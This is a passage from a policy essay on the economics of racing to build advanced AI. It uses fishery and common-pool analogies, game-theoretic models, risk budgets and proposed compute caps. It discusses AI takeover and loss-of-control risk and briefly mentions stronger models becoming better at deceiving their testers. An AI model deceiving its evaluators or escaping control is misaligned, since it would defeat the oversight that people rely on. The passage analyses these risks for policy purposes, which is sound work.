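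Fisheries and AI also differ less in visibility than they seem to, because in both the equipment is easier to see than the danger. Officials can count boats, but scientists have to estimate the stock, and off Newfoundland they got it badly wrong. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, mainly because most of them sit in enormous data centres. Nobody has a comparable way to find out how close a secret model is to escaping control.

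AI companies have released new models every few months for years, so they have had repeated chances to reward or punish each other's restraint. The essay's single-round model describes only a race in which some lead becomes permanent. But a temporary lead can also be a reason to cheat. In one calculation in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country secretly keeps developing AI while the leading country observes a 36-month pause. The cheating country overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. Cheating benefits the country in this case only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the country can use it before either side finishes.

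### What if racers lose control?

The essay includes an objection to its own argument. A lone racer gets the payoff of 4 only if it can control what it builds, and racing makes that less likely. If control fails, the payoff from racing alone may be closer to 1, which makes the game more like a stag hunt.

How dangerous racing must be before a developer prefers mutual restraint depends on how much it values each outcome, not only on how it ranks them. Suppose a developer values winning alone at 100, mutual restraint at 60 and losing control at 0. If its rival holds back, the developer prefers to hold back too only if racing carries more than a 40 percent chance of losing control. At 10 percent it still prefers to race, although everyone else would bear the same danger with no chance of winning. If it valued mutual restraint at 95, a danger of just over 5 percent would be enough to deter it.

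Even a very large danger may not deter a developer that expects its rival to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hits all players equally. The risk appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, and a worse catastrophe doesn't slow them. This reasoning makes sense if somebody will deploy a dangerous system anyway, because holding back then gives up the prize without avoiding the disaster. It doesn't apply if the rival would also wait, which is the case the essay discusses. Evidence of danger can therefore turn the race into a stag hunt, in which the developers will still race unless each expects the other to stop.

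### A budget of tolerable risk

It is still unclear what resource AI development uses up. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a common-pool resource as one that many users share, that regenerates over time and that people can't easily be kept from using. AI capability fits this description poorly because using it doesn't reduce it. One participant in the online discussion considers whether the resource could be a world without dangerous AGI but calls this a stretch. It is hard to quantify such a resource or to say how use reduces it and what replenishes it.

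A budget of tolerable risk is the best answer to the first two objections. Suppose a society will accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over the whole development of advanced AI. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. If H is the sum of the monthly hazards, the probability of survival is

exp(−H).

A 10 percent budget therefore allows an H of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. A hazard of 1 percent a month uses this up in about ten and a half months, while a hazard of 0.1 percent a month would take almost nine years. A constant hazard eventually exhausts any budget, whereas in the fishery a catch of 96 kilotonnes can continue forever if the stock stays at 600.

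This matters for an AI Futures Project proposal examined in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). The proposal would cap the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example at 1 percent a month, and outside assessors would estimate that risk. If three companies each stayed exactly at the cap and their risks added up, they would use up a 10 percent risk budget in three and a half months. After 18 months the chance of a catastrophe would be about 42 percent, even though no company had exceeded its cap. To stay within a risk budget, a regulator would also have to limit the companies' combined risk.

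Engineers already use similar accounting on a smaller scale. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for monitoring the risk of a single AI system, sets a maximum allowable risk for each of the datasets, the hardware and the models, and these three limits add up to the system's risk budget. A regulator could divide a budget among companies in the same way, if it could measure how much each one used.

People disagree widely about how large the budget should be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants companies to prove that they can keep the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. If the risk were 1 percent a month, a company would use up a year's allowance in less than three seconds. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much risk of extinction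 a planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. In one version of its model, the answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value quickly, the planner accepts very little risk, however fast the economy would grow, but the planner accepts much more if the value falls slowly.

#### Comparison with a carbon budget

A carbon budget works on similar arithmetic. Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so a limit on warming implies a limit on that total. In 2021 the UN's climate panel estimated that emitting another 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 would leave an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last twelve and a half years. Every country draws on the same budget, and emitting more slowly only makes it last longer.

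But carbon dioxide stays in the air, where instruments can measure it, while a month of risk that passes without a catastrophe leaves nothing to measure. If the hazard is constant, the survivors face the same danger after ten months as on the first day, and a company can argue that society should accept another 10 percent risk just as it accepted the first. If the government agrees every time, the budget does not limit the total risk. A risk budget therefore depends on a government keeping its promise even after the danger appears not to have materialized.

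Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* includes something more like a physical stock. It treats the disaster as if it happened when technology crossed an unknown threshold, and each advance uses up part of the distance to that threshold. Stopping ends the danger because the levels developers have already passed have proved safe. But nobody knows how much distance is left, and if the hazard is the same at every level, getting this far safely gives no information about it.

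#### When slowing down uses more of the budget

Going slower doesn't always reduce risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, and step risks, which come from a single event such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

Suppose running today's models carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a month, and moving to the next generation adds 3 percent however long it takes. A developer that makes the move in 12 months adds 0.09 to H, which fits within the 10 percent budget. Taking 24 months adds 0.15, which exceeds it. The slower route is better only if the developer uses the extra year to make the models safer. In Gan's calibration, too, if developers learned nothing from safety research, each month of delay would increase the total hazard, and even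 a rule chosen to benefit all developers together would not slow them down.

### A safety margin that research rebuilds

If developers do learn, the comparison with a fishery becomes closer. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research and institutions can handle AI up to a level that rises at a constant speed. In their model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is above that level, and there is no danger if it is below.

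Suppose safety advances by 0.4 units a year and a racing developer advances by 1. After one year, a developer that started at the safe level is 0.6 units above it. If it then pauses, safety takes 18 months to catch up, and its existing models remain dangerous until then. If it had advanced by 0.4 units a year from the start, it could have continued indefinitely without danger. Keeping to that pace is much like setting a fishery's catch equal to the growth of the stock, and it calls for a limit on speed instead of a fixed total.

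Safety knowledge grows only if people work on it, whereas fish breed without help if the fleet leaves them alone. In Gan's model, half of the normal progress in safety depends on compute that a company sets aside for it. The safety margin would therefore recover more slowly during a pause if companies used their chips only to serve customers than if they also used them for safety research. What researchers learn from today's models may also fail to protect people from later ones. Finally, a smaller safety margin doesn't reduce a company's revenue until a disaster happens, whereas fishing becomes less profitable as fish become scarce.

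### Do the developers' risks add up?

A total allowable catch works because it limits the total weight of fish caught, which is what depletes the stock. Ten tonnes caught by one boat deplete it as much as one tonne caught by each of ten boats.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on how advanced the leading developer is, so a rival just behind adds no danger of its own. Under a cap of 100 units of total compute, five developers could use 20 each, or one could use 80 and the other four 5 each. If compute determines capability, the second arrangement allows a much more dangerous AI. A limit on the total therefore might not limit the danger at all, but a ceiling on each developer's capability would.

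Gan assumes instead that every developer adds hazard and that a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future profits of all. Under these assumptions, a ceiling on capability is incomplete, because fifty developers just below it could together be more dangerous than one slightly above it. In a version of the model where each developer carries a fixed amount of hazard, Gan calculated the total risk for one to five developers and found that it rises with their number, even though each may develop more slowly when it has more rivals.

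Suppose three developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all three would fail in exactly the same circumstances, perhaps because they use the same flawed method, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 10 percent. If their failures are independent, it is 27 percent. It cannot exceed 30 percent, the sum of the three individual chances.

The better assumption probably depends on the danger. If the main fear is that AI becomes uncontrollable beyond some level of capability, the most advanced developer matters most. If the main fear is that somebody will steal, misuse or carelessly run a model, the sum across developers is a better guide, because each additional developer creates another opportunity for that to happen. A cap on total compute makes much more sense against the second kind of danger.

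### Invention as a common pool

Economists compared innovation with fishing long before anyone proposed a cap on AI. Kitch's *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* recounts Yoram Barzel's 1968 argument that using technological information resembles using fisheries, public roads, and pools of oil and water. An invention may become more profitable as its market grows, so a single owner of the idea would wait for the best moment to develop it. If the idea belongs to whoever develops it first, a firm that waits may lose it. Firms therefore invent too early and waste much of the gain in racing each other. Only one firm can be first, so developing the idea uses up the opportunity. Barzel's remedy was to grant or auction the exclusive right to develop a technology, much as a government might give a fishing ground a single owner.

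Later economists studied how many firms such a race attracts. In the patent races that Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz modelled in 1980, each new competitor reduces the others' chances of winning but ignores their loss. In 1983 Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts, and found the same common-pool problem when anyone may compete for a reward. A government that pays for research by contract can decide how many teams work on it.

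Even a few competing firms can together spend most of what a prize is worth. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that a patent race between patient firms is equivalent to a contest in which they spend money to improve their chances of winning. In the standard contest, where all firms choose their spending at once, three equal firms together spend two thirds of the prize's value and ten spend nine tenths. If firms instead choose one after another and see what earlier firms have spent, five to ten of them spend very nearly all of it. Open-access fishing similarly ends with no profit for anyone.

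AI companies also compete for scarce chips, electricity and researchers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that duplicated research and bidding wars for talent would continue even if the companies ignored the danger of catastrophe. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) distinguishes this crowding, which raises everyone's costs, from the harm users do by leaving less of a resource for others. By raising costs, crowding can partly offset overuse. A shortage of chips may therefore slow the AI race a little, as a shortage of fish slows fishing. But factories produce more chips every year, so this restraint may not last.

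The common-pool argument gives a good reason to expect duplicated work and haste, but it doesn't prove that there is too much research overall. When one firm finds a better method, others can build on it, which is why governments often subsidise research. The case for a cap therefore also depends on the danger of catastrophe.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) applies the idea of a commons to ethical guidelines for AI rather than to the speed of development. In its simulations, 100 researchers work in groups of up to 20, and each decides whether to make the sacrifice needed to follow a norm. If too few in a group do so, every member risks losing part of what they have. Researchers tend to copy others who are doing better.

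A researcher benefits from following the norm only if their choice is likely enough to decide whether the group succeeds. Suppose each member would lose half of what they have, on average, if the group failed, and would give up 5 percent to follow the norm. The chance that one researcher's choice is decisive must then be more than 10 percent. That chance falls from certainty in a group of one to almost zero in a very large group. Cooperation therefore does best in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice and people believe that failure would cause large losses.

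This is mildly encouraging for a cap, because only a few companies train frontier AI. But the model has no resource that can run out, and in it a group that fails harms only its own members, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the companies that had held back. LaCroix and Mohseni themselves warn against simply applying conclusions from other social dilemmas, such as climate change, to AI.

### If knowledge leaks, is there a race?

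A developer has less reason to hurry if its rivals will soon catch up. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that rivals usually do, and that the contest between the United States and China has no finish line. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, but revealed little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Knowing that the approach worked had helped competitors decide where to put their effort.

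Companies also copy each other through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. On this evidence, a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too.

Gan considers the extreme case in which every developer publishes its discoveries about capability immediately. No developer could then get ahead of the others. Each would also bear all the hazard its research added, because that research would advance everyone's AI together. In the model, developers then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. This remedy would not work in a fishery, because boats can share a catch only by dividing it. In practice, however, AI companies publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever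 they publish.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some countries and companies have kept technological leads for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and practical skill, which are harder to copy than an algorithm. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent a permanent lead even if an AI can improve itself.

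That last point is the weakest part of their case. Even a short lead could matter if progress accelerates as Gan assumes. In that model, the second half of the advance takes less than four months, which was the gap between o1 and R1. Copying also doesn't remove the danger, and where risks add up, it can increase them by bringing more developers to the frontier.

A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest for good will hurry to build it, even if that expectation is mistaken and its rival would catch up four months later. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more.

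## Why developers race and what a common limit changes

In several economic models of the AI race, a developer keeps the gain from arriving early but shares the danger with its rivals, much as a boat owner keeps the whole catch but bears only part of the damage to the fish stock. In all of them, competing developers take more risk than they would choose together. The models differ on whether each new developer makes the race worse and whether limiting compute makes it safer.

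### Cutting corners to finish first

Much of this work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

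How fierce the race is depends on two numbers. The first, μ, is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. The second, e, is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind at all, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The lower safety only matters if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Balancing the two gives

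s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and 80 percent of races do.

Suppose a rule makes every team choose complete safety. All scores fall by the same amount, so the most skilled team still wins and each team's chance is still 1/n, but the disasters stop. The teams were giving up safety for an advantage they could not all have. This is the basic argument for a common limit, and it explains why a company might want a rule it would not follow alone.

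More surprisingly, teams in the model also take more risk when they know more about each other. The figures below give the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's skill is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a leader that sees a rival close behind takes very few precautions. The measurements a cap needs could have this effect, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which public knowledge of capabilities usually reduces the risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The danger of measuring therefore depends on the type of race, and it matters less if a limit comes with the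 measurements.

### The cost of one month's delay

The model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out time. The teams in it choose once and the race ends, so it can't show what a slower pace would achieve. Gan's November 2026 model adds calendar time.

Three developers go through the takeoff period that begins with the Automated Coder. Each uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research, chooses a share for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. A developer slows down by choosing a smaller share for capability research. Even a large cut delays arrival only modestly, because total compute keeps growing. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent postpones arrival from 18 months to about 22.

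If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a company worth B, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership, which Gan sets at three times B. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every company and the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival to the prize by exp(κ), where κ measures how much the market rewards being early. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of both its rivals then has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level.

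Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it leaves people exposed to existing models for longer. The value of a month, V, is the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. When all developers put half their compute into capability research, the extra learning lowers total hazard by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, so V is a little over 8 percent a month.

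Three things decide whether a single developer accepts the delay:

1. It counts only part of the benefit. Its own systems carry 1/N of the industry's hazard, where N is the number of developers, so its delay reduces the danger by V/N.
2. It has to wait a month longer for everything it hopes to earn. This costs r, the monthly discount rate, as a fraction of its expected payoff.
3. It becomes less likely to win the prize. Its chance, 1/N when all are level, falls by κ(N − 1)/N². As a fraction of its expected payoff, this costs κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

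The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, a developer that waits one month loses 0.25 percent from the delay and 2.5 percent from lost chances, a total of 2.75 percent. The developer counts only a third of the hazard saved, so V has to be three times that total, or about 8.3 percent.

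Under a common rule all three wait together. The industry's hazard falls by the full V, nobody loses ground, and somebody still wins the prize. Waiting is then the only cost, and the hurdle is

V ≥ r,

or 0.25 percent a month. Developers who would refuse a month's delay on their own unless it reduced the hazard by 8.3 percent would jointly accept it for one thirty-third as much.

### Racing, a common rule and one developer's restraint

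| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% for the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is almost a complete halt at first. But compute doubles every six months in the model, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. By then, 0.06 percent of compute is more than three times what half of it was at the start. The long slowdown therefore still leads to the most advanced AI, provided that chip factories keep up this growth for almost six years.

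The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what politicians have discussed. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In the model, the best common rule that delays development by a year lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 for the unlimited rule. That is a large reduction for one year, but the chance of catastrophe remains close to even.

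Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common limit. If one of the three adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This is about 27 percent of the reduction if all three were held to that share. The restrained developer also arrives about four years after the others, which cuts its chance of the prize from a third to about 1 percent. A milder limit of 10 percent would lower the risk to 68 percent if one developer adopted it, and to 52 percent if it applied to all three.

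Gan shows that when N developers are nearly level, they respond to a rival's small slowdown by slowing too if the ratio of the prize to B, Π/B, is greater than N(N − 2), and by speeding up if it is smaller. With three developers and a prize worth three times B, the two quantities are equal, so a small slowdown by one does not change what the others do. Rivals may therefore not follow a company that slows down to set an example.

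For the same reason, a mere promise to follow the common pace would not last. At that pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, far below the racing hurdle, so each developer would gain by secretly speeding up.

#### Would liability or safety rules do the same?

A racing developer ignores most of the shared danger and also wants to win the prize. Gan removes these incentives one at a time. If speed no longer affects who wins, the developers cut research to 0.33 percent and the risk falls to 12 percent. If each developer instead counts the full hazard its own research adds but still competes for the prize, research falls to 3.1 percent and the risk to 33 percent. Both incentives are needed to explain a race at 50 percent, because a developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed.

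Strict liability would resemble the second change, since it would make a company pay for the harm its research causes. But nobody can collect damages from a company that no longer exists. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the failures that could end in extinction can also cause smaller disasters, for which a company would still have to pay. If so, well-designed liability could deter both. The 33 percent in Gan's calibration suggests that even perfect liability would leave much for a common rule to address.

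Compulsory safety work loses some of its effect when developers remain free to choose their speed. If a rule makes all three developers use 25 percent of their compute for safety, they raise capability research to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. Developers also offset part of the benefit of more productive safety research by speeding up. If safety research were a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but it ends at 66 percent because the developers go faster.

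### How much depends on the inputs

The first row of the table above is an assumption. The AI Futures Project proposed 18 months, three companies and a 75 percent chance of AI takeover "for the sake of example". Gan adds a research share of 50 percent and then chooses κ so that developers in the model race at that share. The 8.3 percent hurdle follows from these choices. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if AI companies race this hard, and what a common rule would then achieve, but not whether they do race this hard.

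A second calibration starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan takes this figure from a 2022 forecast in which the group Samotsvety estimated the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for a racing developer, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Multiple of the common-rule hurdle | 33 | 6.9 |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
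| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |

The common rule remains very slow in the 25 percent case, but its benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest for the prize also explains less of the difference between racing and a common rule, 44 percent instead of 65 when averaged over the two orders of removing the incentives. Many AI researchers are more optimistic still. Their median estimates in surveys are between 5 and 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. Below about 12 percent, the losses from waiting and the shared danger are enough to push developers past the assumed 50 percent share without any prize.

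Other inputs change the size of the effect more than its direction. If the market rewards a head start half as strongly, developers use only 8 percent of their compute for capability research and the risk is 49 percent. If the reward is twice as strong, they use as much as they can and the risk is 81 percent. If takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the common rule still makes it very slow, at 84 months, with a 4 percent risk.

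More serious doubts concern what the payoffs leave out. The common rule is the one that would suit the companies' owners. It leaves out deaths and losses outside the companies, which would be reasons to go slower, and the delay to medicines and growth, which would be a reason to go faster. It also leaves out what the companies earn from customers in the meantime. The model includes danger only until the takeoff ends, as though the finished AI were safe. Each developer also chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't slow down when it reaches a safety threshold, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

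The difference between one developer's restraint and a common rule depends much less on the inputs, because a developer who slows down alone loses ground under almost any values chosen for them.

### If developers published everything at once

In Gan's model, immediate publication of all capability findings ends the race just as a common rule does. If one of three developers then cuts its research enough to delay their shared frontier by a month, its rivals are delayed by a month too, so its chance of the prize is still one third. The whole industry's hazard falls by V, because no rival has a separate frontier that keeps advancing. The developer therefore weighs the full V against r, exactly as it would under a common rule, and the average research share falls to 0.06 percent. No authority has to set that pace, but someone would have to make sure that all findings are published.

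This differs greatly from what companies usually call open source, which means releasing a finished model. A company that publishes its methods four months late has a four-month head start, which multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.35 when κ is 0.075. A company that keeps its best work private while reading everyone else's has even more to gain.

The AI Futures Project proposes a weaker version of the same incentive. Companies would have to spend a share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then not have to decide which research is really about safety, which the group considers very hard. It suggests starting with 5 percent of compute,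 in case companies use all of it for capabilities anyway, and raising the share to perhaps 25 percent once the rule is working.

Open access to research findings removes the reason to be first, unlike open access to a fishing ground, which makes crews hurry. But published methods also make it cheaper for new developers to enter. If those developers build and run their own systems, and each system adds to the danger, publishing findings could create the same problem as an open fishery, where each new crew adds to the depletion.

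### Does another developer make the race worse?

In Gan's main case, the hurdle rises with the number of developers, from 5.0 percent a month for two to 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four, because each developer has more rivals to beat and takes into account a smaller part of the shared danger. Two developers put 11 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. Four developers put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance rises to 81 percent.

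In this calculation, each new firm brings its own chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes instead that all firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which helps it reach AGI first, and safety. When there are more firms, each has fewer resources but uses a larger proportion of them for speed, so total speed and the danger when AGI arrives both increase.

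When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption* finds a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible at an expected loss.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about numbers. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in competition, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player who is more careful than the others therefore loses strength without making anyone safer, and in equilibrium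 all players choose the same level of restriction.

In the simplest version, the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. If v is the value of winning compared with the harm from a catastrophe, and a is how strongly the contest favours the stronger technology, the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is

1 / [1 + N(N + v)/((N − 1)av)].

Players who care ten times as much about the catastrophe as about winning (v = 0.1) still accept large risks when the contest is very decisive (a = 30). The risk is 42 percent with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. When the contest is less decisive (a = 3), two players accept a risk of only about 7 percent.

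Adding more developers discourages risk-taking because relaxing safety precautions slightly is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while dying in a catastrophe is just as bad however many others die too. This holds only if the prize is no greater than the harm from a catastrophe. A single developer would still be safer than two.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a team's poor safety causes harm only if that team wins. Each team is less likely to win when there are more teams, so it worries less about its own precautions. Extra teams can still reduce the risk when skill is very important and each team knows only its own skill. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. In that case, only teams with little skill cut corners on safety, and such a team rarely wins against four others.

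Polborn's model fits best if the danger comes from the most advanced system alone, and Gan's fits best if every developer adds to the danger. In either case, Polborn's result is a weak reason to welcome new developers. The effect is also small for the number of companies now at the frontier, since going from three players to five lowers the risk from 39 to 32 percent.

In the same model, the player who values winning most determines how reckless everyone is, since this player must be willing to stick to any equilibrium. A cap that leaves out the most reckless developer would leave the danger almost unchanged, and would mainly take away the others' chance of winning.

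### When a compute cap backfires

Safety research needs compute too, so limiting every company's compute may not make the race safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous AGI is when it arrives changes direction at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can then pursue safety as well as speed. A cap on resources would therefore delay AGI however many firms there are, but it could make AGI more dangerous on arrival if there are few firms and would make it safer if there are many.

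A cap that increases the risk from AGI in the model might still be worth having. Suppose it delays AGI by two years but leads each company to cut back on safety, raising the chance of disaster from 20 to 25 percent. If independent researchers and governments could use those two years to reduce the risk by a third, the chance would fall to about 17 percent. The model doesn't include this outside work, so it may overstate the harm from a cap.

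Jensen and colleagues give a more exact condition. Their developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer uses Xₚ units for performance and Xₛ for safety, its performance p and its odds of avoiding a disaster s are

p = BXₚ^β and s = AXₛ^α p^(−θ).

A and B are constants. β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer multiplies all its compute by some factor k, its odds of safety change by a factor of k^(α − θβ). More compute therefore makes it less safe if θβ is greater than α, and safer if θβ is smaller. The researchers find that among identical developers, a higher price for compute reduces the risk if and only if

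θ > α/β.

The same condition applies if a regulator limits each developer's compute instead of making it more expensive. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of safety are 9 to 1, and a cap halves every developer's compute. If θ is 2, meaning safety gets much harder as systems improve, the odds rise to about 12.7 to 1. If θ is 0.5, they fall to about 7.6 to 1. These figures assume that developers keep the same split of compute between performance and safety. They would adjust it, which makes both changes smaller but doesn't reverse them.

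Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. If stronger models become better at deceiving their testers, θ is probably high, which favours a cap. It could be low or even negative if customers buy only reliable systems. Jensen and colleagues point out, for example, that few people would buy a self-driving car unless it was capable and safe. But people can test a car on the road many times before they rely on it, whereas nobody can learn from repeated losses of control over a superintelligence.

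A cap can also backfire by bringing rivals closer together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's skill is public knowledge, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster. If a cap restrains mainly the leader and halves its lead to 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 percent chance. A rule that slows everyone equally would leave the lead unchanged.

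Jensen and colleagues find a related effect with subsidies. If making systems more capable also makes them much harder to keep safe, helping a weaker developer catch up leads both developers to neglect safety. A small subsidy to one of two equal developers can also increase the danger. A very large subsidy makes disaster extremely unlikely, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about losing and can use its cheap compute for safety. Favouring one company this heavily would be hard to defend politically and would give it enormous power.

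Gan's common rule limits only capability research and leaves each developer's safety share at 5 percent, so it doesn't take compute away from safety. A cap on total compute could. When θ is 0.5, halving all compute makes a disaster more likely, but halving only the compute used for performance raises the odds of safety from 9:1 to about 10.7:1.

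## What a cap could limit and how it could be shared out

A cap's effect on safety depends on which compute it restricts, so a proposal has to specify exactly what it limits. Most proposals limit the amount of arithmetic in a single training run. Others limit the speed of a group of connected chips, how a company divides its compute, which models it may use for research, or the risk that outside assessors think it is taking. Very few limit the total compute of all developers.

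### The size of a training run

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose the strictest limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list. Before starting, they would have to submit their code and data and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

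Chips can do more operations per second when each operation uses less precise numbers. The treaty would therefore count either the operations a developer actually performs or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. It would also set a stricter limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that already exist when it takes effect. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those weights, but they could limit how much people improve the models.

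*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally and finds that four specify thresholds. The four are the treaty, a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

| Proposal | Largest run allowed (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring starts at (FLOP) | Fastest cluster allowed (FLOP/s) | Reason or aim |
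|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | No limit, but monitoring above 16 H100s | Stay below the danger level for 2025 methods, with a margin for better ones |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given | Give governments a way to pause frontier training |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | Prevent superintelligence for 20 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | Keep AI short of AGI and superintelligence |

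Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they say nobody can reliably predict this before training it. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous either, and they consider setting the limit too high far worse than setting it too low. Their proposed limit on training compute is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would mostly prevent further growth. In January 2026, Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* described the largest training runs as approaching that size.

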